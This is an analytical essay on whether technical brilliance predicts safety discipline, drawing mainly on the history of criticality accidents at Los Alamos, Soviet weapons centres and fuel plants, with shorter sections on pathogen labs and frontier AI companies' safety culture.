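# Does technical brilliance predict safety discipline? Evidence from weapons laboratories, pathogen laboratories and frontier AI companies

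## The assumption and what would test it

Some research can kill people when it goes wrong. Physicists who build nuclear weapons handle metal that can give off a lethal burst of radiation in a fraction of a second. Microbiologists grow pathogens that can infect a worker, who can then spread the infection through a city. A handful of companies train AI systems that several of their own founders have called a possible threat to human survival. All these fields attract outstanding people, and many outsiders assume such people will take the precautions their work calls for.

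Technical brilliance means outstanding skill and knowledge in one's research field, as shown by record, rank or reputation. Safety discipline means taking the known precautions every time, including when hurried, unobserved or confident. A researcher who follows a rule 99 times out of 100 knows the rule but will still break it dozens of times over a few thousand operations.

### The case for trusting experts

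The argument rests on knowledge, self-interest and selection. Experts understand the hazard better than any inspector, often because they discovered it. They also work closest to it, so an accident would hurt them first and might end the careers of those who survived. Long training also removes careless people, because supervisors stop trusting them with dangerous material.

Some historical evidence supports this. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts how Arthur Compton, who led one of the laboratories of the wartime atomic bomb project, weighed the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By the novelist Pearl Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, later insisted that ignition was impossible. In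 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Biologists disagreed about whether the pause was needed, but they complied. According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), staff at nuclear experimental facilities went further and set out, unprompted, to draft safety guidance for the plants that processed the same materials.

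These were large decisions, made in a group with colleagues watching. Colleagues had already talked Berg out of one planned experiment. Safety discipline mostly concerns small, routine decisions that someone makes alone, and a scientist who acts admirably in committee can still be sloppy at the bench.

Self-interest looks like the weakest support for the assumption. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, lists inventors whose own work harmed them. Max Valier, a rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with a lead product he insisted was safe. The list leaves out inventors who came to no harm, so it proves little about inventors in general. The companion argues more convincingly that founders of bold ventures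 tend to overestimate their chances, because optimistic people are more likely to start them. This means a field can select for optimism as easily as for care.

Experts can also agree on the physics and still disagree about how much danger to accept. AI Impacts describes a case from around 2000, when a group of physicists calculated that the chance of a new particle collider producing matter able to destroy the Earth was at most two in a hundred million, and called that safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this bound implied 120 expected deaths, and that no one would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help make such judgements.

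### The same assumption about AI companies

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker called AI disaster scenarios self-refuting because, in his view, they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He also argued that governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign devices, and that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks in the early twentieth century. The second argument is in tension with the first, because if regulation and redesign caused the decline, the engineers' gifts were not enough on their own, and nobody can count on the same decline in a field that lacks the regulation.

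Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog essay from about 2022, applies the assumption to whole companies. It says that the leaders, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all had AI safety in their culture, and that the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, cared less. It argues that slowing the leaders would therefore hand the lead to less careful rivals. But the essay also attributes the pattern to the fact that people already worried about AI safety had founded or funded the leading companies. That history of a few founders gives no reason to expect capability to make a company careful, or to expect that care to last once other companies catch up.

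*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, takes the opposing view that "corner-cutting is often competitive." Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw in its flight control system. Both are still very large companies. For AI, the companion cites xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while, according to a headline of the time, its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the top laboratories have similar capabilities but differ in safety, and that laxer ones may pull ahead because they release sooner.

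Scandals picked from the car and aircraft industries show that careless companies can thrive, but not how often they do. A blogger's impression of a company's culture does not measure its conduct, and neither does its reputation. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company". Outsiders can learn his aim from this, but little about the company's daily practice.

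### Skill, knowledge, willingness and controls

The phrase "careful experts" combines four things that can vary separately. For a virologist who studies how a virus enters cells, research skill makes the experiments work. Knowledge of the hazard includes knowing which steps throw droplets into the air and how long the virus survives on a glove. Willingness to follow rules affects whether the virologist changes that glove when hurrying to catch a train. The organization's controls determine whether the room has filtered air, whether anyone checks, and whether a safety officer can stop the work.

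At nuclear plants, some of the four have been present without the others. McLaughlin and colleagues studied 22 accidental chain reactions in such plants and traced none to faulty calculations by the safety analysts, so the specialists' skill did not fail. At a Japanese fuel plant in 1999, knowledge of the hazard was lacking, as staff at every level had a weak grasp of what could set off a chain reaction.

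People who are willing to act safely can also lack the means to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, as coming to agree that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, though none can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Replacing those employees with more brilliant or more conscientious ones would not change the competitive problem.

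### Chain reactions, containment and types of control

When a neutron splits a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new fission neutrons that each neutron produces. After 100 generations, a thousand neutrons fall to about 370 if *k* is 0.99 and grow to about 2,700 if *k* is 1.01. When *k* is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself, and physicists call the material critical.

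Neutrons that escape through the surface of a lump of fissile material split no atoms in it. A larger lump has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so each material has a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a reaction under given conditions. Critical mass also depends on shape, because a sphere leaks the fewest neutrons and a long thin pipe leaks many. Atomic Archive's *Critical Mass* explains that it can be lowered by surrounding the lump with a neutron reflector, a material that bounces some escaping neutrons back in. European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* gives 10.0 kilograms for a bare sphere of plutonium-239 metal and 4.5 kilograms for one inside a steel reflector. In a water solution at the most dangerous concentration, less than 0.9 kilograms is enough. The core in Louis Slotin's fatal accident at Los Alamos in 1946 weighed 6.2 kilograms,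 which was below critical mass on its own, and it went critical when a reflector closed around it.

A criticality accident is an unintended self-sustaining chain reaction. Most fission neutrons emerge at once, but a small share follow seconds to minutes later. While the reaction still needs those late neutrons to keep going, it grows slowly enough for someone to intervene. Beyond a threshold called prompt criticality, it no longer needs them, and the power rises too fast for anyone to react. Heat then expands the material, or forms bubbles in a solution, and this cuts the burst short, so the accident does not resemble a bomb. McLaughlin and colleagues compare its reach to that of a small benchtop chemical explosion, because it endangers the workers in the room but rarely anyone beyond the site.

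The main danger in pathogen laboratories is a laboratory-acquired infection, which someone catches by working in a laboratory or through contact with one. Biosafety levels grade containment from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A level combines physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, with rules on training, clothing and entry.

That mixture reflects a general distinction. An engineered control is a physical feature, such as distance, shielding or the shape of a vessel, that protects people even when someone errs. An administrative control is a written rule, limit, sign-off or training requirement, and it protects only if people follow it. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for workplace safety research, ranks five kinds of measure:

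1. eliminating the hazard
2. substituting something safer
3. engineered controls
4. administrative controls
5. protective equipment such as gloves and respirators

The top three generally work better because they depend little on the people they protect. The bottom two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors, which is to say safety discipline. So a clean record behind thick shielding is poor evidence of careful staff, because they may have made many mistakes that the shielding kept from causing harm.

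### What a list of accidents can and cannot show

Slotin was among the most experienced people in the world at that task, so his case is enough to refute the claim that experts are always careful. But no number of similar stories can establish that experts are less careful than other people, because that claim is a comparison.

Elite laboratories handle the most dangerous material, so a slip that would be minor in an ordinary laboratory can kill someone. Writers then remember the deaths, particularly those of famous people. An accident count also can't be converted to a rate without knowing the number of people, hours or operations exposed to the hazard. For nuclear materials there is almost no comparison group, because amateurs are not allowed to handle plutonium.

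The nuclear plants show why accident counts need to be compared with the amount of work done. In roughly their first decade of work with significant quantities of fissile material, the plants reported no criticality accidents. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one a year. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the early operations were small and that production had since grown enormously. They also mention a suggestion that attention to safety had not kept pace. The accident count alone cannot separate these explanations.

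An invented example shows how far a count can mislead. Suppose that two laboratories keep full records for ten years.

| | Elite laboratory | Ordinary laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous operations | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Accidents | 5 | 2 |
| Accidents per 1,000 operations | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that an accident kills someone | 40% | 5% |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 0.1 |

The elite laboratory has two and a half times as many accidents as the ordinary one, but its accident rate is a quarter as high. Someone who counted only fatal accidents would expect to find two at the elite laboratory and probably none at the ordinary one, and would wrongly conclude that the elite staff were less careful. Despite its more careful staff, the elite laboratory is still the deadlier workplace, with 0.2 expected deaths per 1,000 operations against 0.1, because its material is much more lethal.

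Even the complete table does not conclusively show that the two laboratories have different accident rates. If their true rates were the same, the ordinary laboratory would still have two or more of the seven accidents about one time in eight by chance. Serious accidents are rare, so real records often contain too few to rule out chance.

### Comparisons that say more

One better test compares the same people under different controls. If brilliance kept experimenters safe, moving them away from the apparatus would make little difference. Hugh Paxton, who worked at the Los Alamos site for critical experiments, recalls in the foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues' review that the staff there had a number of accidental bursts of radiation. The experts kept making errors, but nobody was harmed because a quarter of a mile separated the operators from the apparatus. Paxton contrasts this with a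 serious accident in the laboratory's plutonium processing, where safety depended on working practices instead of distance or shielding. That contrast is weaker evidence, because the processing workers were doing a different job.

Investigators can also follow one institution through a reform. Soviet plants, for instance, had replaced nearly all their hazardously shaped vessels by 1968, and their accidents became much rarer. But institutions tend to make several reforms at once. The plants also gained dedicated safety staff, written standards and more attention from managers in those years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Managers also tend to reform after an unusually bad run, which would probably have been followed by a better one anyway.

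The most direct test of the assumption compares people of different expertise who do the same task with the same material and equipment. Surveys of laboratory workers and databases of injuries and infections come closest, because they can include people who had no accident. But they are hard to interpret because senior researchers often do less bench work than their students, may do riskier procedures when they are at the bench, and may find it easier to leave a mishap unreported.

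## Physicists assembling bomb cores by hand: Los Alamos, Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov, 1945 to 1997

A critical experiment measures how much fissile material, in a given shape and with a given reflector, will sustain a chain reaction. Bomb designers in the 1940s needed these figures but could not calculate them reliably, because they had only rough data on how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium metal. So physicists at Los Alamos built up assemblies piece by piece and counted neutrons as they went.

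Counting neutrons works because a subcritical assembly still multiplies neutrons from an outside source. One source neutron produces *k* more on average, those produce *k*² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *k*). The multiplication is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. After adding each piece, the experimenter plots the reciprocal of the multiplication against the number of pieces. The points fall toward zero as the assembly approaches criticality, so extending the line shows roughly how many pieces would make it critical.

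An experimenter who takes this measurement at every step can get close to criticality fairly safely. The danger comes from skipping the measurement, or from adding a piece in a way that lets a slip of the hand complete the assembly.

### Daghlian and Slotin

Harry Daghlian was 24 and had joined Los Alamos before finishing his doctorate. On the night of 21 August 1945, with only a security guard present, he was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, around a plutonium core by hand. The core, which later killed Slotin, weighed 6.2 kilograms and consisted of two nickel-coated hemispheres. Each brick weighed 4.4 kilograms, and the full stack of 236 kilograms took more than 50 of them.

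As Daghlian moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to withdraw the brick, but it slipped and fell onto the center. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the extra reflection took the core past prompt criticality and caused about 10¹⁶ fissions. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart.

Daghlian's dose was about 510 rem, and the guard's was about 50 rem. A rad measures the energy that radiation leaves in the body, and a rem adjusts that figure for the damage each type of radiation does. Without treatment, 400 to 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. McLaughlin and colleagues write that Daghlian died 28 days after the accident, but this seems to be a mistake. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* and Linda Hall Library's *Harry Daghlian* (2022) both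 give the date of death as 15 September, 25 days after the accident.

Nine months later Louis Slotin had an accident with the same core. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) describes him as perhaps the world's foremost expert on handling dangerous quantities of plutonium. He had put together the core of the first nuclear bomb tested.

The best account of that afternoon is a memo written a week later by Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was working in the same room. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints it. Alvin Graves, who planned to do some of these experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said that he lacked the materials. Then he remembered that plutonium cores for the coming bomb tests in the Pacific were in the building, and offered to do the demonstration "in about two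 minutes." Schreiber replied that he would leave if it was going to take two minutes but would stay for half an hour. He wrote that he was joking, since "we all had confidence in Slotin's ability and judgment."

This time the reflector was a pair of hollow beryllium hemispheres that fitted around the core. The core sat in the lower hemisphere, and Slotin lowered the upper one over it with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the upper hemisphere touched the lower one, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver in his right hand. Fewer neutrons escaped as he narrowed the gap.

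The screwdriver slipped and the gap closed. People in the room saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin flipped the outer shell off, probably within half a second. The burst produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, less than a third of Daghlian's, but Slotin was leaning over the assembly. He received about 2,100 rem and died on 30 May, nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

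### What Slotin knew and left out

The simplest precaution was a pair of small spacers, which the laboratory introduced after Daghlian's death to stop the beryllium shells from closing completely (Zeilig, *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*, 2016). Accounts differ on what Slotin did with them. Wellerstein writes in *The blue flash* (2016) that Slotin removed a spacer right before the slip. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had provided wedges and that they failed. According to the security guard, Patrick Cleary, whose account appears in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the screwdriver slipped while Slotin was prying the shells apart to take the spacers out, and they all fell.

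None of these witnesses is ideal. Schreiber was at a bench about 15 feet away and only glanced over occasionally, and Cleary did not know what the sphere was. But the accounts agree that spacers were available and were not holding the shells apart when the gap closed.

Slotin also knew of a safer way to do the same demonstration. Schreiber told Zeilig in 1993 that Slotin should have fixed the upper shell in place and raised the lower half toward it. If he had slipped, the lower half would have dropped away and widened the gap. "Louis knew this, of course," Schreiber wrote, but apparently thought he could get by with the simpler arrangement.

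Slotin and Daghlian had both taken part in the Dragon experiment, in which observers stood behind concrete blocks and used a cord to release a slug of uranium. The slug fell through a hole in a larger uranium assembly and made it supercritical for about a thousandth of a second. Two bursts were larger than planned, but nobody received more than about 25 rad. *Lessons Learned From Early Accidents at Los Alamos* (Malenfant, 2023) adds that a safety committee including Enrico Fermi and Richard Feynman had reviewed the plan. So the laboratory already knew how to use barriers, remote release and outside review when an experiment seemed dangerous enough, but it did not apply them to stacking bricks.

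Many accounts add that Fermi warned Slotin he would be dead within a year if he went on this way. The New Yorker, Zeilig and APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) repeat the warning in slightly different words, and none names anyone who heard it. The story may well be true, but this is the kind of remark people attribute to a famous man after a death, so it is weak evidence that Slotin ignored a personal warning.

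The stories about Slotin's character need similar care. K. Z. Morgan, a health physicist, told Zeilig that Slotin had once stripped to his shorts and dived into a reactor's water tank to adjust an experiment because he did not want to wait for the reactor to shut down. Morgan was recalling this some 50 years later. Robert Brode, a Berkeley physicist, wrote in 1946 that automatic safeguards were lacking largely because Slotin insisted they weren't needed, but he was repeating what visitors had told him.

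According to APS News, Slotin flouted safety protocols. Schreiber, who was there, thought Slotin had "nominally complied with" the existing rules, because monitors were running and several qualified people were watching. If Schreiber was right, the rules required very little. In 1996, Malenfant wrote up the accident in the format of a modern incident report and blamed both the experimenter and the managers. He thought that familiarity had led to contempt for the hazard, and that managers had been negligent in not imposing controls after three earlier accidents.

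There had also been a near miss. According to APS News, the physicist Robert Wilson watched a member of the group stack cubes of enriched uranium hydride, then noticed that the neutron counter was not working. It lit up as soon as it came back on. Adding a few more cubes could have been lethal. Wilson complained furiously to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave for the first bomb test the next day and dropped the matter.

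Schreiber wrote in his memo that everyone present except the guard and one colleague knew enough about critical assemblies to object, but no one did. If a nervous beginner, rather than a brilliant physicist, had proposed to balance a beryllium shell on a screwdriver, at least one of them would probably have objected.

Wellerstein stresses the circumstances more than Slotin himself. He suggests, though he calls this speculation, that doing an unplanned demonstration on a tight schedule, in front of an audience, made a slip more likely. Poor planning seems to have been routine, since Slotin's friend Philip Morrison called the demonstration "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" in a letter that the Los Alamos Historical Society has published.

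### A quarter of a mile away

Los Alamos stopped assembling cores by hand. Its deputy director, Darol Froman, banned such experiments until staff could run them remotely, according to *Lest We Forget*, a letter to the editor in the Los Alamos Daily Post. Staff ran the first remote experiment on 13 April 1947 from a control room a quarter of a mile from the assembly.

The New Yorker quotes a request for "more liberal use of the inverse-square law" in a memo written soon after Slotin's accident. Radiation from a small source spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. Someone 400 meters away therefore receives 1/160,000 of the dose at one meter, before counting what the air absorbs.

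Schreiber saw a risk in remote control. Slotin had stopped the reaction by hand, and if nobody had been at the table, it might have grown into a real explosion. Schreiber therefore wanted remote control only with fast, reliable shutdown devices.

The physicists still made mistakes with the new equipment. Between 1951 and 1960 Los Alamos had five more accidental bursts with metal assemblies. The shutdown system caused the 1951 accident. The crew had finished measuring how close two large pieces of enriched uranium could come under water, and triggered the shutdown. One piece rose so quickly that the moving water swung the two together, which caused about 10¹⁷ fissions but gave nobody a radiation dose. *A Study of the Accidental Radiation Burst*, the laboratory's analysis, estimated an average power of 15 megawatts for a fifth of a second.

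The Jemima accident of April 1952 is the clearest case of expert error. The assembly was a stack of enriched uranium plates, each 267 millimeters across and 8 millimeters thick, in two parts that a machine brought together. The crew had already joined ten plates, six below and four above. They then tried 11 because two people had done the calculation independently and made the same mistake. The rules required them to plot the reciprocal of the multiplication against the number of plates, which would have shown clearly that 11 was too many, but nobody had done so. The burst came to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ fissions, five times Slotin's, and again nobody received any radiation.

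A second expert's calculation was a poor safeguard here, because both people could have the same wrong idea of how the assembly would behave. The graph was based on measured neutrons and would have shown the error, but only if someone drew it. The distance protected the crew whether or not anyone drew the graph.

Lady Godiva was a bare sphere of about 54 kilograms of enriched uranium that Los Alamos used to produce short bursts of neutrons. In February 1954 an operator apparently mishandled a control rod and set off a burst about six times the usual size. In February 1957 the crew moved a large mass of graphite and polyethylene close to the sphere for an experiment. Either they underestimated how many neutrons it would reflect, or it slumped closer than they intended. The burst reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, 40 times as many as in Slotin's accident, and left the uranium so warped and oxidized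 that repair was impractical. The operators, a quarter of a mile away, received no significant dose. By the inverse-square law alone, a person at that distance would get about 1/4,000 of the dose that Slotin's burst gave at one meter.

These bursts do not show that the physicists had become less careful after 1946. They were running more ambitious experiments, some meant to go supercritical, and may reasonably have accepted more mistakes because these now damaged equipment instead of killing people.

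The laboratory later planned for such errors. *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, by Geer, Koontz and colleagues, relied on knowledgeable staff and good practice as well as built-in protection. But by its calculations, distance, with shielding in some places, would protect people even from an accident of 10¹⁹ fissions, about 80 times the Godiva burst of 1957.

### Sarov, 1953 and 1963

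Sarov, then called Arzamas-16, was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. By 1953 its physicists had a machine that raised the lower part of an assembly toward a fixed upper part while the operator sat in an adjacent control room. Steel stops set how close the two parts could come. On 9 April 1953 an operator, working alone at lunchtime against the regulations, fitted 5-millimeter stops instead of the planned 10-millimeter ones. The assembly, with about 8 kilograms of plutonium, produced about 10¹⁶ fissions, and some 70 grams of the core melted.

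That is about as many fissions as in Daghlian's accident, and this operator was also alone when he made a slip. But he was in another room, and he and his supervisor received only 1 to 1.6 rad, when they went in to look two hours later. The investigators concluded that the machine had no safeguard against negligent operation. Sarov dismantled it and built successors with fast automatic shutdown.

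Ten years later, in the same building, remote control did not help because two people had walked up to the machine. The facility chief and the operations engineer had built an assembly around a plutonium core without first doing the required test on another machine. On 11 March 1963 they left it in place while they adjusted the lifting mechanism with unauthorized attachments. The two parts closed, and the automatic shutdown did not work because its detectors were not operating.

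The chief received about 370 rem and the engineer about 550. Both had radiation sickness, recovered and went back to work. The burst was about half the size of the 1953 burst. Distance is an engineered control only if something physically keeps people out while the material can go critical. Otherwise it depends on whoever decides to go in, and here the person in charge of the facility made that decision.

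### Chelyabinsk-70, 1968

Chelyabinsk-70 was a second Soviet weapons center, in the southern Urals. On Friday, 5 April 1968, its staff built a hollow sphere of enriched uranium surrounded by a thick reflector of natural uranium. Two specialists stayed after working hours to repeat the assembly with one change, a solid polyethylene sphere in the hollow center. Polyethylene contains hydrogen, which slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily.

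The machine could not lower the upper half of the reflector by remote control, so the senior specialist lowered it with an overhead hoist while the junior one stood beside the assembly and guided it with both hands. Their safety depended on keeping the lower half well below the core. The rules required it to be 20 millimeters above its bottom stop, which would have left a gap of 100 millimeters below the core. After the daytime experiment, they had left it 90 millimeters above the stop, so the gap was only 30 millimeters.

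They had also switched off a warning instrument after the daytime assembly and left it off. The rules called for a third specialist in the control room and a health physicist, but the control room was empty and nobody had told the health physicist about the evening's work. As the upper half came down at about 100 millimeters a second, the assembly went past prompt criticality.

The emergency system dropped the lower reflector and stopped the reaction after about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions. The junior specialist, half a meter away, received 2,000 to 4,000 rem and died after three days. The senior one, 1.7 meters away, received 500 to 1,000 rem and died after 54 days. After the accident he was still able to estimate both men's doses, and he wrote in his log that the polyethylene had contributed more than he expected.

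Both men had theater tickets for that evening. The investigators blamed their "overconfidence and haste," and noted that the senior specialist had disregarded a basic rule of the trade: "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." They also found "insufficient control by facility managers and health physics personnel." The tickets probably added to the hurry, but managers were responsible for preventing two people from running the experiment at night with an empty control room.

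This accident closely resembled the 1957 Godiva accident at Los Alamos. In both, experienced people used polyethylene and apparently misjudged its effect. The Godiva burst was twice as large, but it destroyed only the machine. The Soviet specialists had their hands on the hoist and the reflector, and they died.

### Sarov, 1997

By 1997 Sarov had a machine with a fast shutdown system and a control room behind about three meters of concrete. The staff still had to stack the parts by hand before the machine could bring them together remotely. On 17 June that year, an experimenter set out to rebuild an assembly that had worked in 1972. He was working alone in the cell and had not completed the paperwork. McLaughlin and colleagues describe him as an expert, confident that he was recreating the 1972 assembly.

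He took the dimensions from the 1972 logbook. The copper reflector had an inside diameter of 167 millimeters and an outside diameter of 205, but he wrote the outside diameter as 265. Since a hollow sphere's wall is half the difference between its diameters, one wrong digit changed the design as follows:

| | Outside diameter | Copper thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 logbook | 205 mm | 19 mm |
| As he copied it | 265 mm | 49 mm |
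| As he built the lower half | 258 mm | 45.5 mm |

He used 258 millimeters because the laboratory had no larger copper shells. A complete reflector of that size would have held about three times as much copper as the original. He had placed the uranium core on the lower half and was positioning the first upper shell, only 8 millimeters thick, when it dropped onto the assembly and made it supercritical.

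He saw the flash, left the cell, closed the safety door and reported the accident. He had absorbed about 4,850 rad and died within three days. The automatic system lowered the table, but the assembly stayed together and kept reacting for six and a half days, until a team lifted most of it off with a remotely operated vacuum gripper. Radiation in the control room stayed normal.

Anyone could have made the copying error. A colleague reading the logbook might have caught it, and so might measuring the neutron count after adding each layer of copper, because the count would have risen faster than the 1972 results predicted. He believed he was repeating a proven design, which gave him a reason to think neither check was necessary.

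### Where people stood

McLaughlin and colleagues describe 15 accidents with bare or reflected metal assemblies, including several at other American sites. In ten, the operators were at a distance or behind shielding, and none received a significant dose. In the other five, people were working at the assembly. Four of these accidents were fatal, killing five people in total, and the fifth gave two people radiation sickness.

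The size of the burst made much less difference:

| Accident | Fissions | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the assembly** | | |
| Los Alamos, 1945 | 10¹⁶ | 510 rem, fatal |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2,100 rem, fatal |
| Sarov, 1963 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 550 rem, survived |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000–4,000 rem, fatal |
| Sarov, 1997 | 4 × 10¹⁵ in the first spike | 4,850 rad, fatal |
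| **People at a distance or behind shielding** | | |
| Los Alamos, 1951 | 10¹⁷ | insignificant |
| Jemima, 1952 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | none |
| Sarov, 1953 | 10¹⁶ | 1.6 rad, on later entry |
| Godiva, 1957 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | insignificant |

The hands-on group may be missing small bursts that hurt nobody, because early experimenters had fewer instruments to record them. That could make hand assembly look deadlier per accident than it was. Missing records would not explain why bursts far larger than Slotin's did no harm in the remote group.

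### Did skill breed carelessness?

Investigators and colleagues often blamed the accidents on confidence. Schreiber wanted managers to move people to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous. Confidence plausibly causes accidents because a required measurement looks like a waste of time to someone who is sure of the answer, and experts are more often sure. The senior specialist at Chelyabinsk-70 guessed the effect of the polyethylene, the experimenter at Sarov relied on a success from 25 years earlier, and the Jemima crew trusted a calculation over a graph.

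Investigators, however, look for causes after something has gone wrong. The same people had presumably felt just as confident before many assemblies that went well, but nobody reported on their state of mind then.

Laboratories also let almost no one except experts handle the material. At Chelyabinsk-70 the work required formal qualification, which the senior specialist had held for ten years and the junior one for six. Slotin complained in a March 1946 letter quoted by Zeilig that he was one of the few experienced bomb assemblers left at Los Alamos. Nearly every victim would therefore be an expert even if experts were ten times as careful as everyone else.

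The few people of lower standing in these records did not do noticeably better. Daghlian had far less experience than Slotin and had his accident first. At Chalk River in Canada, around 1950, a technician was filling a reactor tank with a pump that stopped unless someone pressed a button about every ten seconds. He jammed the button with a chip of wood and went to help two physicists on top of the reactor, which then went critical beneath them. People at every level evidently take shortcuts, though these cases are too few to show who takes them most often.

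So the claim that skill made these physicists careless remains unproven. The evidence that their standing weakened the checks on them is better. One of Slotin's colleagues said they stayed silent because they trusted him, and the man who broke the rules at Sarov in 1963 ran the facility. Schreiber addressed this problem in 1946 by recommending that several people see each plan in advance, with any one of them able to veto it, and that observers attend each new assembly to stop anything they thought hazardous.

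Malenfant, who spent decades running critical experiments, puts more weight on the individual. In his 2023 talk he told specialists that safety is "a state of mind" and that people, not regulations, prevent accidents. The accidents partly support his view, since written rules did not protect people who ignored them. But even conscientious crews make mistakes, and Godiva's record allows a rare estimate of how often. Its operators made well over 1,000 intended bursts and had two accidental ones, or at most about one for every 500. The rate for hand assembly is unknown, but if it was also one in 500, a physicist who did 100 assemblies had about an 18% chance of at least one accident.

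## Plutonium and uranium plants: 22 accidents and a tenfold fall in their rate

Like the physicists who assembled bomb cores, the operators of plants that purified plutonium and uranium worked within arm's length of material that could go critical. But the operators usually lacked the physicists' expertise in chain reactions, and they depended on limits, vessels and instructions that other people had designed.

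McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 criticality accidents in these plants from 1953 to 1999: 13 in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Nine people died and three survivors lost limbs. In 21 of the accidents the material was in a solution or slurry. A chain reaction needs less material in solution than as metal, and liquids also leak, siphon into the wrong tank and separate into layers.

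### Many causes, few of them mechanical

The first accident happened in March 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex where one staff physicist handled criticality safety part-time. The rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required certain vessels to stay empty, but staff were ignoring both rules. Two operators emptied two of the vessels that should have been empty into a third. The log listed the third vessel as empty, but it already held 5 liters from an unrecorded transfer. The liquid foamed and grew hot. The operators had no training in criticality, so they poured the solution back, finished their shift and told no one. Managers learned of the accident two days later, when one of the operators fell ill. He lost both legs.

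McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 accidents had several causes. They concluded that human error was the main cause in every case, that equipment failure was at most a minor factor, and that supervisors, upper management and regulators bore some responsibility each time.

The finding about regulators is less firm than some of the others, because many of the accident accounts mention no specific failing by a regulator and the reviewers relied on their general judgement. They also acknowledge that drawing lessons was subjective, because investigators seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking.

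The finding about calculations does not mean that specialists made no mistakes. At a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho in 1978, water leaked into a chemical feed for about a month and diluted it, and uranium built up in a column until it went critical. In the plant's 1974 safety analysis, specialists had got the physics right and identified dilution as a danger, but had wrongly assumed that the feed would also have to stop before an accident could happen. Equipment also failed. The valve leaked, the density alarm did not work, and a chart recorder had been out of paper for more than two weeks. But all three faults were easy to repair, and the staff had skipped the required sampling, which would have revealed the dilution.

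People with more authority than the operators broke rules too. At Mayak in 1960, a shift production engineer changed a log to show 400 grams of plutonium, the legal limit, in a vessel that held 682. In 1968, a shift supervisor there had two operators drain solution into an unapproved 60-liter vessel, and a chain reaction severely injured one of them. Everyone evacuated, and the radiation control supervisor forbade the shift supervisor to go back in. The shift supervisor tricked this colleague into leaving and entered the room alone. He apparently tried to move or empty the vessel, which set off a larger burst, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues trace at least one fatal accident to a supervisor's anxiety to get a process back within its limits before management noticed, a description that fits this case.

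### Why a narrow vessel is safe

A long thin pipe leaks many neutrons because all the liquid in it is close to a wall. Adding liquid makes the column taller but not wider, so below a certain diameter a pipe standing on its own cannot go critical, however much solution it holds. In a wide tank, added liquid forms a compact mass with more of the liquid far from the surface.

For a cylinder of radius *R* and height *H*, physicists estimate the leakage from a quantity called the buckling:

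B² = (2.405/*R*)² + (π/*H*)²

More neutrons escape when B² is larger. Making the cylinder taller shrinks only the second term, and in a narrow vessel the first term is much larger. American plants used a kind of 11-liter bottle about 13 centimeters wide. Making it infinitely tall would lower its B² by only 1 or 2 percent. A tank 46 centimeters wide holding about 50 liters has a B² about 80 percent lower than the bottle's.

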